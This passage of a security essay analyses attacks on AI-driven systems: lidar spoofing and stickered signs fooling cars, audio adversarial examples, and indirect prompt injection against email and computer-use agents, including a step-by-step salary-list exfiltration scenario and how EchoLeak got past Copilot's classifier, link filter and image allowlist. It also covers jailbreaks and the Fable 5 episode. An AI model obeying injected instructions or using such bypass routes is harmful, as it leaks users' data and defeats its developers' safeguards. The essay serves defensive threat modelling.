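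*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) removed the attacker's need to know the model and proposed a defence based on occlusion. A real vehicle a few metres ahead blocks the lidar's view of the road behind it, while a small group of forged points does not. A program can check for this difference without changing the neural network.

### Lidar attacks at distance and at speed

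Sato, Suzuki and colleagues carried out the missing road tests several years later. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, they attacked a lidar on a moving car from the roadside. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h on a private road, and the attack began about 110 metres away. They tried to stop the detection software from finding a pedestrian who stood near the lane.

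With one recent lidar, the attack at 60 km/h succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Sato and colleagues also attacked a lidar that uses pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether a returning pulse matches one the device sent. At 60 km/h, this attack always succeeded beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. Without any attack, the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time in that range, so the laser may have made no difference there.

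The same team also attacked a vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, another open-source system. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h after the laser removed most of the lidar points representing the inflatable car. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a forged wall. These tests are the most direct evidence that a lidar attack can change how a vehicle moves, but the site's restrictions kept speeds low. The vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby points rather than with a trained model, so the collision involved signal spoofing but no adversarial example.

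Sato and colleagues assumed a flat, straight road and described their equipment as costly. They saw no major technical obstacle to using the attack on public roads, but they did not test it on a robotaxi and acknowledged that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) also covers detection of the attack.

An attacker can also make a vehicle misjudge its own position. Some vehicles work out where they are by comparing each lidar scan with earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, but assumes that the vehicle locates itself using lidar alone. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the attack work better in cities and indoors, where a scan contains many features. They also developed a defence that uses inertial sensors, which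 measure the vehicle's movement and don't depend on light from outside. It detected the attacks and reduced the error, so a vehicle that uses these sensors may be much harder to mislead than the earlier study suggests.

### From one wrong frame to the brakes

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and its lidar produces ten frames a second. In one frame, the detector falsely reports a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead. The report first goes to a tracker, which links detections from successive frames and estimates how each object is moving. If the tracker requires three detections in a row, it discards this one. The car travels about 1.4 metres between frames. Even if the software had braked hard for that tenth of a second, the car would have slowed by only about 3 km/h.

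A deliberate attack can last longer than one frame. Cao and colleagues applied each successful forgery to the next 15 frames, or about a second and a half, and with 60 points it still worked more than 75% of the time on average. If each frame independently had a 75% chance of success, the attacker would get three detections in a row within those 15 frames about 98% of the time. Tracking, which is good at filtering out stray errors, is therefore a poor defence against this attack. Detectors that combine several frames might do better, but *ATLAS* notes that published tests have mostly used early single-frame detectors.

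The software then combines the lidar's result with those of other sensors, a step called sensor fusion. If the car brakes when either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by forging the lidar signal alone, but has to attack both sensors to hide a pedestrian. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, creating a false one requires attacking both, while hiding a real pedestrian requires attacking only one. With two sensors, neither rule protects equally well against both attacks, so the designer has to decide which error is worse.

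According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles*, driving systems that fuse camera and lidar data can normally recognise false lidar points that clearly conflict with the camera image, but researchers got around this by placing the points more carefully. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) tests an attack that forges matching evidence for both sensors. The test edited stored images and point clouds, so it doesn't show that an attacker could deceive both sensors at once on a road.

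If the false vehicle remains after sensor fusion, the car's response depends on its planning software. By default, Apollo needs at least 15 metres to steer around a stationary obstacle, so in the simulator it stopped for the much closer one that Cao and colleagues had forged. A car with more room might change lanes, which could be harmless or dangerous depending on the traffic. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), an attack that hides an object leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the fusion, the attack continues without long gaps and the car is already close to the object.

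A car that remembers road signs may accept a false one after recognising it for only one second. It may have no second sensor to check the reading, since lidar measures a sign's shape but can't easily read the number on it. If the car only displays the limit, the driver can ignore a sudden "5 km/h", but a car that adjusts its speed automatically might brake in front of a lorry.

### A crash without a break-in

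Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign or aims a laser at a car from the roadside might cause a crash without logging in to the car, changing its data or gaining any right to control it. A crash is worse than most of what an intruder can do with an administrator's password.

Marshall and colleagues' comparison of the stop sign attack to elevation of privilege describes the attack's danger better than its method. The attacker can make the car brake, although only the driver or the driving software is supposed to control the brakes. But a pedestrian who steps off the kerb can do the same without gaining any privilege. Both influence the surroundings that the car is designed to respond to, which gives them no authority within the car.

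The other STRIDE categories fit some of the attacks.

| What the attacker does | Nearest STRIDE category | A defence that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts stickers on a sign or projects a picture | None, if the system is the car alone | Compare the sign with a map or another sensor |
| Places a mirror beside the road | None, if the system is the car alone | Compare the lidar with a camera |
| Puts a sticker on the camera lens | Tampering | Inspect the lens and test the camera |
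| Sends forged laser pulses | Spoofing | Check that returning pulses are the lidar's own |
| Keeps a false obstacle in front of a waiting car | Denial of service | Detect the forgery and move the car to safety |

The term "spoofing" fits forged pulses well, because the lidar registers an attacker's pulse as an echo of its own. Manufacturers added pulse fingerprinting, a simple form of authentication, to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and Sato and colleagues want them to strengthen it for security. Authentication can't help with a stickered sign, because the light does come from the sign.

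*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack in which a dotted sticker on the lens changes how the camera records every object it views. The attacker must physically alter the vehicle's equipment, so this is tampering in the ordinary sense. Putting a sticker on a road sign also counts as tampering if the threat model treats signs as part of the system. The model would then have to include the road authority, which can repair a sign but can't update the car's software.

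### Cybersecurity, safe design or vandalism

Carmakers already have rules for deliberate attacks and for the limits of sensors, but a stickered sign falls awkwardly between them.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicles in the countries that apply it, including European Union members. A manufacturer must have a management system for finding and treating cyber risks over a vehicle's life, and must assess the risks to each type of vehicle. The regulation defines cybersecurity as the protection of vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes forged messages, such as false satellite-navigation signals, and a forged lidar return is fairly similar. A stickered sign is harder to fit to the definition because the camera, the first electronic component involved, is working properly. However,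 manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list, and sign recognition is a function of the vehicle.

Manufacturers and their suppliers can use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard, to assess cybersecurity risks. Engineers describe how an attacker could cause harm, then rate the severity of the harm and the feasibility of the attack. A car ignoring a stop sign would rate high for severity. Stickers are cheap, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that making them work on a particular car is often difficult, so the feasibility rating should depend on tests of that car. The method doesn't require the attacker to break into a computer, so I think a carmaker should include stickered signs in its cybersecurity analysis even if it doubts that they are a cyber threat in the strict sense.

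ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera failing to recognise a faded or dirty sign. It leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. Graffiti that happens to confuse a car therefore falls under ISO 21448, while the same marks designed to confuse it are a matter for security engineers. The car cannot distinguish the two cases, and many of the remedies are the same, such as training on damaged signs and checking the signs the camera detects against a map.

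Safety engineers may ignore the stickers because someone placed them deliberately, and security engineers may ignore them because nobody has attacked the electronics, so each team may leave the work to the other. The manufacturer is responsible for the design in either case, and suppliers are responsible for the work they have agreed to do. One team should maintain the list of sign failures, whatever their cause, and the other should review it.

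Defacing a road sign is vandalism in most places, whether or not computer-crime law also applies. The vandal is responsible for the damage and possibly for a resulting crash, and the road authority is usually responsible for restoring the sign. This works adequately when people can no longer read the sign, but less well for stickers designed to look like ordinary graffiti, because a road crew may see that drivers can still read "stop" and leave the sign for later. The authority would need to know that the marks affect some cars, and the manufacturers are best placed to tell it.

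Researchers who find these flaws already report them as security problems. Wang and colleagues told the maker of the car that missed the stop sign, and Sato and colleagues notified companies that use lidar in automated vehicles. A manufacturer can fix its detector after a report, but it can't easily find out whether anyone is using the attack, because a misread sign may leave nothing unusual in the car's records. To investigate, the manufacturer would need the camera images from before the error and, if the attack used stickers, a photograph of the sign taken before somebody removes them.

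## Voice assistants and AI agents that obey hidden commands

Voice assistants and AI agents take orders. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser, on its owner's behalf. If an attacker gets one of these systems to accept an order, it acts with its owner's authority without the attacker logging in. By contrast, someone who puts stickers on a road sign can influence a car but gains no authority over it.

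### One recording, two transcripts

Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can alter a recording so that it sounds almost the same to a person, but speech-recognition software transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. They attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, with full knowledge of its weights.

A transcript is harder to control than an image label because every letter has to come out as planned. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames a second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank. It then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many sequences lead to the same sentence t, and the probability of t is the sum of theirs. For a recording x, Carlini and Wagner looked for a quiet change d that made t likely:

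minimise ‖d‖₂² + c · (−log P(t | x + d)), with d no louder than τ.

The constant c balances the two aims. Each time they found a solution, they lowered the loudness limit τ and searched again, until they could find no more. A single gradient step fools many image classifiers but could not produce a chosen sentence, so they took up to 5,000 steps.

The attack succeeded every time on 100 recordings, with ten wrong target transcriptions for each. On average, the added sound's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Each example took about an hour to make on one graphics card. The attack could also make classical music transcribe as speech, which needed a louder change, and make speech transcribe as nothing, which needed a quieter one.

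These files worked only when the software received them directly, and playing them through a loudspeaker to a microphone destroyed the effect. Slight random noise also destroyed it, unless Carlini and Wagner made the files to withstand noise, which required a change to the audio about 10 decibels louder. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that another attack from 2018, CommanderSong, worked over the air, but its developers had tested it only on music. These results do not reliably predict how today's assistants would respond.

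Suppose a clip sounds like a weather forecast but transcribes as an order to unlock the front door. In a dictation program, this produces a typing error that the user can delete. In a home assistant that controls the lock, the same error lets in someone who had no right to enter, which is elevation of privilege. If the assistant also checks whose voice it is, the attacker has to pass as the owner too, which is identity spoofing. He might do this by altering a recording of the owner. A spoken PIN would be a better defence, because he can't learn the number by altering the sound.

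An audio clip that transcribes as silence can be used for evasion if a bank transcribes calls to look for fraud, or for denial of service if it makes a voice assistant ignore a call for help.

### How an e-mail agent becomes a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Language models are easy to exploit this way because an attacker can write to them in ordinary sentences. In prompt injection, a model treats text, an image or sound from an untrusted source as an instruction. The injection is indirect if the attacker leaves the material where the model will find it while someone else is using the system, such as in an email or on a web page.

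Suppose an office manager, Maria, has an agent that can read her mail, search the company's files and send messages. She asks it to summarize her unread mail.

1. A stranger has sent Maria an e-mail that includes a request for the salary list, worded for the agent. The mail server delivers it like any other message.
2. The agent's software puts the developer's instructions, Maria's request and the unread mail into one long text, the model's context.
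3. The model treats the stranger's request as part of its task. It produces two tool calls, which are structured requests for the software to do something. One fetches the salary list and the other e-mails it to the stranger.
4. The software carries out both calls with Maria's credentials. The file server checks whether Maria may read the list, and she may.
5. The list leaves the company, and the logs show that Maria's account sent it.

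The access check in step 4 worked correctly, but it tested whose credentials came with the request, not who had asked for the list. A better check would need a record that the stranger had asked for it, and the system lost that information between steps 2 and 3. Changing Maria's password afterwards wouldn't help, because nobody stole it.

This fully meets STRIDE's definition of elevation of privilege, because the stranger got the agent to do something he was not authorised to do. The effect is information disclosure, but he could also have asked the agent to change Maria's records (tampering) or delete her appointments (denial of service). The attack also creates a repudiation problem, because Maria can truthfully deny sending the list but cannot easily prove that she didn't.

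The harm a hidden command can do depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only write summaries, an attacker can only corrupt the summary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that once a model has credentials, injection can also disclose data or make unauthorised changes.

### EchoLeak, a leak without a click

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that let hidden commands work on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

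The attacker only had to send an employee an e-mail. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents and followed instructions hidden in the e-mail. Its answer included an image whose web address contained the confidential data. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, and the request sent the data to the attacker's server.

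Aim's researchers got past several safeguards. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions didn't flag the e-mail because it read like an ordinary business message. A filter meant to remove outside links didn't catch those written in one particular format. Images could load only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere.

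Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details in June, and there is no evidence that criminals used it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system, which is too strong for an attack that only researchers are known to have carried out. EchoLeak improved on an earlier Copilot attack by needing no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier flaw, which could send out data from the user's inbox if the user clicked a link, and which Microsoft fixed in July 2024.

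Experts have also classified EchoLeak in different ways. Reddy and Gujral call it "full privilege escalation across LLM trust boundaries". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), both Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database record it as information disclosure that requires no privileges. These descriptions are compatible, because Reddy and Gujral describe how the attacker reached the data, while the official records describe the result and add that the attacker could start without an account. Microsoft rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the database rates it at 7.5.

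A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent visited the attacker's web address from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing.

In both cases the attack depended on a way to send the data out. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its business assistant by no longer displaying links. This prevents leaks through links even if the model is completely fooled, but an agent that is supposed to send e-mail can still leak data that way.

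### Altered pixels and plain words

Some agents operate a computer from screenshots. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, attacked such an agent by altering the pixels of an advertising banner. They used gradients to choose changes that would make a model asked to locate another item on the page return a position inside the banner. A person would see an ordinary advertisement. This is a classic adversarial example, because the model is wrong about what is on the screen.

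A web page can also contain written instructions to the agent. The model may read every word correctly and still make the mistake of obeying someone who has no right to instruct it. The attacker doesn't need gradients or knowledge of the weights. Training the model to see better won't help, and could make it more vulnerable if it learns to read small print that it used to miss.

Foerster and colleagues also tested a fake cookie notice placed inside an advertisement. The agent clicked on it because it had been planning to dismiss any cookie notice it found. This trick fits neither description, since the notice gave no order and the model read it correctly. The notice was false, much like a phishing page, and might have fooled a person.

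To defend against both attacks, the researchers had a second, independent model check the first one's answers. The altered pixels got past this check even at a strict setting that allowed many false alarms. The second model also had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones without blocking harmless pages.

### Signs that steer drones and cars

Written words can also affect drones and cars controlled by vision-language models, which take images and text together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used signs to attack these models in three tasks: a drone choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing, a drone searching for a particular police car, and a car deciding what to do at a junction or crossing.

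The attack needs only the model's answers, though Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the instructions the operator gave the model. They had another language model suggest short phrases and tried them on the target. They then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours by testing random combinations, keeping the most successful and concentrating further tests on similar ones. The table shows how often the target gave the attacker's chosen answer on images not used in the search.

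| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's answer to a third of the driving questions even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think the signs worked better on GPT-4o because it is better at reading.

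The researchers also printed signs for a test in which a small robot car had stopped behind another robot. GPT-4o told the car to go ahead in 88% of cases with a sign on the robot in front and 4% without one. One of its explanations mentioned that the car might hit something, but still cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Both models date from 2024, and the tests did not include a car sold to the public, so newer or more specialised systems may do better.

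Anyone could read the signs, but optimising their colours still made the attack more effective. In the landing task, a good phrase fooled GPT-4o 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% of the time in optimised colours. A poor phrase in optimised colours worked 6% of the time. The colours evidently affect whether the model acts on the words, so the line between corrupting a model's perception and giving it an order is less clear than the web-page examples suggest.

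The signs also did different things. One was an order for the robot to proceed. Another spoofed an ordinary car's identity by labelling it as a Santa Cruz police car. A third falsely labelled a dangerous roof as safe, which has no obvious STRIDE category.

Authentication is the usual defence against commands from unauthorised people. Burbano and colleagues accept that it could work for a smart speaker that obeys only household members, but there is no fixed list of people who may hold up a sign on a public street. A car that ignored all written instructions would also ignore a worker directing traffic around roadworks. They conclude that the machine must judge whether an instruction suits the situation. I would not leave that judgement entirely to the language model. A separate program that brakes for any obstacle would have stopped the robot regardless of the sign, although it couldn't have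 identified the safe roof for the drone.

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each participant could write text in one place that an attacker might control, such as an e-mail or a code comment. In one of the 41 scenarios, participants tried to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply to the user also gave no sign of it.

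About 3% of roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability in a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The figures may be too low in one respect, since they exclude attacks that caused harm but left a clue.

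Even a low success rate per attempt can be dangerous, because an attacker can send many e-mails for almost nothing. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who made 200 would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attacks never succeed on some tasks and succeed quickly on others. Figures that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show both patterns. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

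Newer models from the same developer do much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the browser tests on its own product, and attackers can invent scenarios that the company didn't include. Still, the improvement is large and weakens any claim that training can't do much about prompt injection.

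Customers can't easily compare how well different developers' agents resist hidden commands. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

Weaker models remain easy targets. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted injections in documents and measured average success rates from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Success also varied with the attack's aim, and against GPT-4o it ranged from 30% for attempts to override its instructions to 100% for attacks in the falsification category. *INFUSE* (2026), a test covering several model families, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when simple automatic checks did. Attacks also interfered with ordinary work, reducing the share of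 users' tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 77.5% to 62.6%.

### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A website might look up a customer by pasting the name from a form into a database command written in SQL. An attacker can then type something that the database runs as another command, such as one to list every customer. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command first, with a blank for the name, and the database treats whatever fills the blank only as a name.

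David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. A database treats commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model predicts what comes next in a single stretch of text, and nothing inside the model marks which words are commands and which are data. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

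Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, and they can also mark outside text or search it for attacks. David C thinks these methods are worth using but only make attacks harder, and he warns buyers about products that claim to stop attacks altogether. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may not be suitable for the task.

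David C claims that a model's distinction between orders and material is a learned habit rather than a boundary. The best objection is the recent fall in attack rates, since a model that refuses nearly every injected order can evidently learn some distinction between the two. David C doesn't deny this, and an attack success rate of 2% within 15 attempts is consistent with a learned habit. By contrast, an attacker can't get past a parameterised query by finding better wording.

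### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

His argument leaves open whether the software around a model can provide the boundary that the model lacks. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed CaMeL, a design meant to provide this boundary. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL splits the work between two language models and an ordinary program. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short piece of code. The other, a quarantined model, reads e-mails and other outside material but cannot use tools or send instructions to the planner. The program, called an interpreter, carries out the plan. It labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call.

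Suppose Maria asks the assistant to send the March invoice to the address in a customer's latest e-mail. Under the plan, the interpreter fetches the e-mail, gets the address from the quarantined model and sends the invoice. The planner wrote these steps before either model read the e-mail, so an instruction in the e-mail to fetch the salary list can't add a step. The instruction may still corrupt the quarantined model's output, but the interpreter will use that output only as an address.

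This is close to a parameterised query, with the plan as the command and the address as the blank to be filled in, but a false address can still do harm. If the e-mail makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the plan runs as written and sends him the invoice. CaMeL's labels are meant for this case. Because the address is labelled as coming from outside mail, the policy could refuse to use it unless it also appears in the company's customer records.

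Policies like this are harder to write for an agent that operates a computer with a mouse. Sending an e-mail has a clear meaning, but a click at a certain position could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out the policies when they adapted CaMeL to such agents. Their planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. Attackers can't add an action to this plan, but they can trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, as the fake cookie notice and the altered banner did. Both attacks succeeded even though the design ruled out injected orders, which is good evidence that injecting orders and manipulating the choice of branch are separate problems.

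### What the boundary costs

Separation makes agents less useful. *AgentSys* (2026) compared defences for a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks involving mail, payments and similar work. Without a defence, the agent completed 63.5% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and 30.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks. *AgentSys* presents a rival design, which let through 0.78% of attacks with no loss of usefulness, so its comparison isn't independent. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model, and CaMeL would probably lose less usefulness with a better planner.

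Foerster and colleagues report a similar drawback on harder tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary computer-using agent, the system with the planner isolated from the screen completed 31 on the first attempt. It completed 62 when it had five attempts at each task and something else picked out the successful one. It also used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that models process. The quality of the planner mattered more than that of the model that processes the screen, so the drawback may shrink as planners improve.

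A company also has to state what the agent is allowed to do. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that defences of this type don't need to recognise an attack, but they do need the intended actions to be clearly specified. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against another design with enforced limits, even when the attacker adapted to it. However, the researchers supplied ideal policies for each task, and in an office somebody would have to write those policies and keep them up to date. A policy that is too loose lets the invoice go to the wrong address. If it is too strict, the agent keeps asking Maria for permission until she approves everything without reading it.

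Confining the agent to a few permitted services is simpler, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if e-mail is one of them, an injected command can still make the agent send out data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the data in each message came from.

An agent can't plan some tasks without reading the untrusted material. If Maria tells her agent to deal with the requests in her inbox, she wants it to act on other people's instructions. The steps depend on what those instructions are, so the planner can't list them in advance. David C recommends that while a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While processing a stranger's email, the agent could offer him one of Maria's free appointments if she lets strangers book them anyway, but it couldn't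 open the salary list.

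## Users who get past a language model's safeguards

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets around the developer's policy on what the model will do, such as a rule that it won't write malware. The user has a valid account, enters prompts through the normal interface and doesn't need to access anyone else's data. In prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider exploits the authority of somebody else's agent.

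### Crafted strings and ordinary language

Some jailbreaks are adversarial examples in the strict sense. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used an optimiser to find strings that, when added to a request a language model would normally refuse, made the model more likely to comply. In the notation used earlier for images, x is the request, d is the added string and the target t is a compliant answer. Many of the strings looked like gibberish, and some found using open models also worked on commercial ones.

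Most jailbreaks are ordinary language that a person can write without computing anything. Kumari's *Explained* mentions specially crafted strings only after several methods that depend on wording. These jailbreaks still count as adversarial examples under the broad definition, because an attacker constructs an input to get an output he has chosen. But unlike a classifier that mistakes a panda for another animal, a model that writes working malware may have made no technical mistake, and its answer is wrong only under the developer's policy. Judging whether a jailbreak has succeeded therefore requires knowing what that policy forbids.

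Automated attacks have also continued to improve. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute developed a powerful new automated attack in February 2026 that needs access only to a model's responses. In April the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many prohibited requests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that more than 1,700 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak against its defences. The two tests involved different systems, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference the new attack made.

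### Why NIST added misuse

Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe harm to a system and its data. After a typical jailbreak, the service still runs, the stored data is unchanged and no secrets have leaked. The victim may instead be a company that has never used the model, if the user attacks its servers with the model's help.

NIST's taxonomy includes misuse as a fourth objective for attacks on generative models. Misuse covers deliberate attempts to get around technical restrictions, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm other people. This category is less necessary for predictive models. A spam filter only returns a label, but a language model can write a poem or an attack program for the same user, so its owner has to restrict what people use it for as well as who can use it.

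The word "technical" excludes cases such as a user plainly asking for malware and the model supplying it. That user has misused the model in the everyday sense but hasn't bypassed any safeguards.

### Privilege, evasion or a broken contract

Elevation of privilege is the most tempting of the older labels, because the user obtains something the developer has withheld. The label fits best when other people are authorised to have what the user obtains. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. A Fable user who unlocked the Mythos abilities reserved for those partners would be close to an ordinary user who acquired an administrator's powers. The label fits less well if the developer withholds the answer from everyone,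 or if the user could get the same answer from a search engine.

In the narrow sense, evasion means getting a request past a separate classifier meant to block it. Fable has such classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Evading them resembles getting malware past a scanner, except that the scanner protects the person receiving the file, while Fable's classifiers mainly protect people outside the conversation. The term fits less well when a model has no separate classifier and has only learned to refuse. It also doesn't indicate how dangerous the answer was.

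Violating the terms of use is a breach of contract, and a user can do it without a jailbreak if the model answers a question that the terms forbid. A researcher who has permission to test the safeguards can also defeat them without breaking any agreement. Anthropic, for example, invites researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

The labels suggest different defences: checking who may use which abilities, improving the classifier, or closing accounts. "Misuse" is the better general name because it covers getting past any kind of safeguard, but a threat model still has to include what the user gained.

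### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

The US government took Fable offline three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
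| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, whether or not they were in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. CNAS, a Washington think tank, calls the order the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

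The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CNAS says the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. According to The Decoder, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them maliciously (Fortune, 2026). It described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". Fortune (2026) also relayed a claim by the news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. There is no public evidence for this, but if true, it gave the government a stronger reason to hurry than the Amazon report alone.

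### Whether the behaviour was a bypass

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, that it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same ones. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code.

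Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence. The main outside judgement comes from Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not being paid. She told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that the researchers had asked Fable to help find and patch bugs, and that this was "the model working as intended" for defence. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she argued that all AI models need to help defenders in this way.

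But Moussouris also said that Fable had refused one version of the request before complying with another. If the two requests amounted to the same thing, at least one response was a mistake, and she presumably thought it was the refusal.

Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and gave Fable a larger one than any earlier model had. Suppose a classifier scores requests for risk from 0 to 100, and only those above 60 are dangerous. A cautious developer might block everything above 30. A user who rewords a request to lower its score from 40 to 25 has evaded the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A "narrow harmful" jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

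The Amazon researchers got an answer that the safeguards were set to block, but Moussouris could still be right that giving it served the model's purpose.

Anthropic's description of the episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is a little generous, given the exploit code. Security professionals develop exploits every day, but in a later post Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects to block for Fable. Still, if the tests on weaker models are accurate, they are strong evidence that the code gave an attacker almost nothing new.

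Other commentators mostly agreed that the finding was small. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, called the jailbreak minor at most, though it admitted knowing very little about the details. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down. These positions are compatible because a company may have good reason to comply with an emergency request before anyone knows whether the emergency is real.

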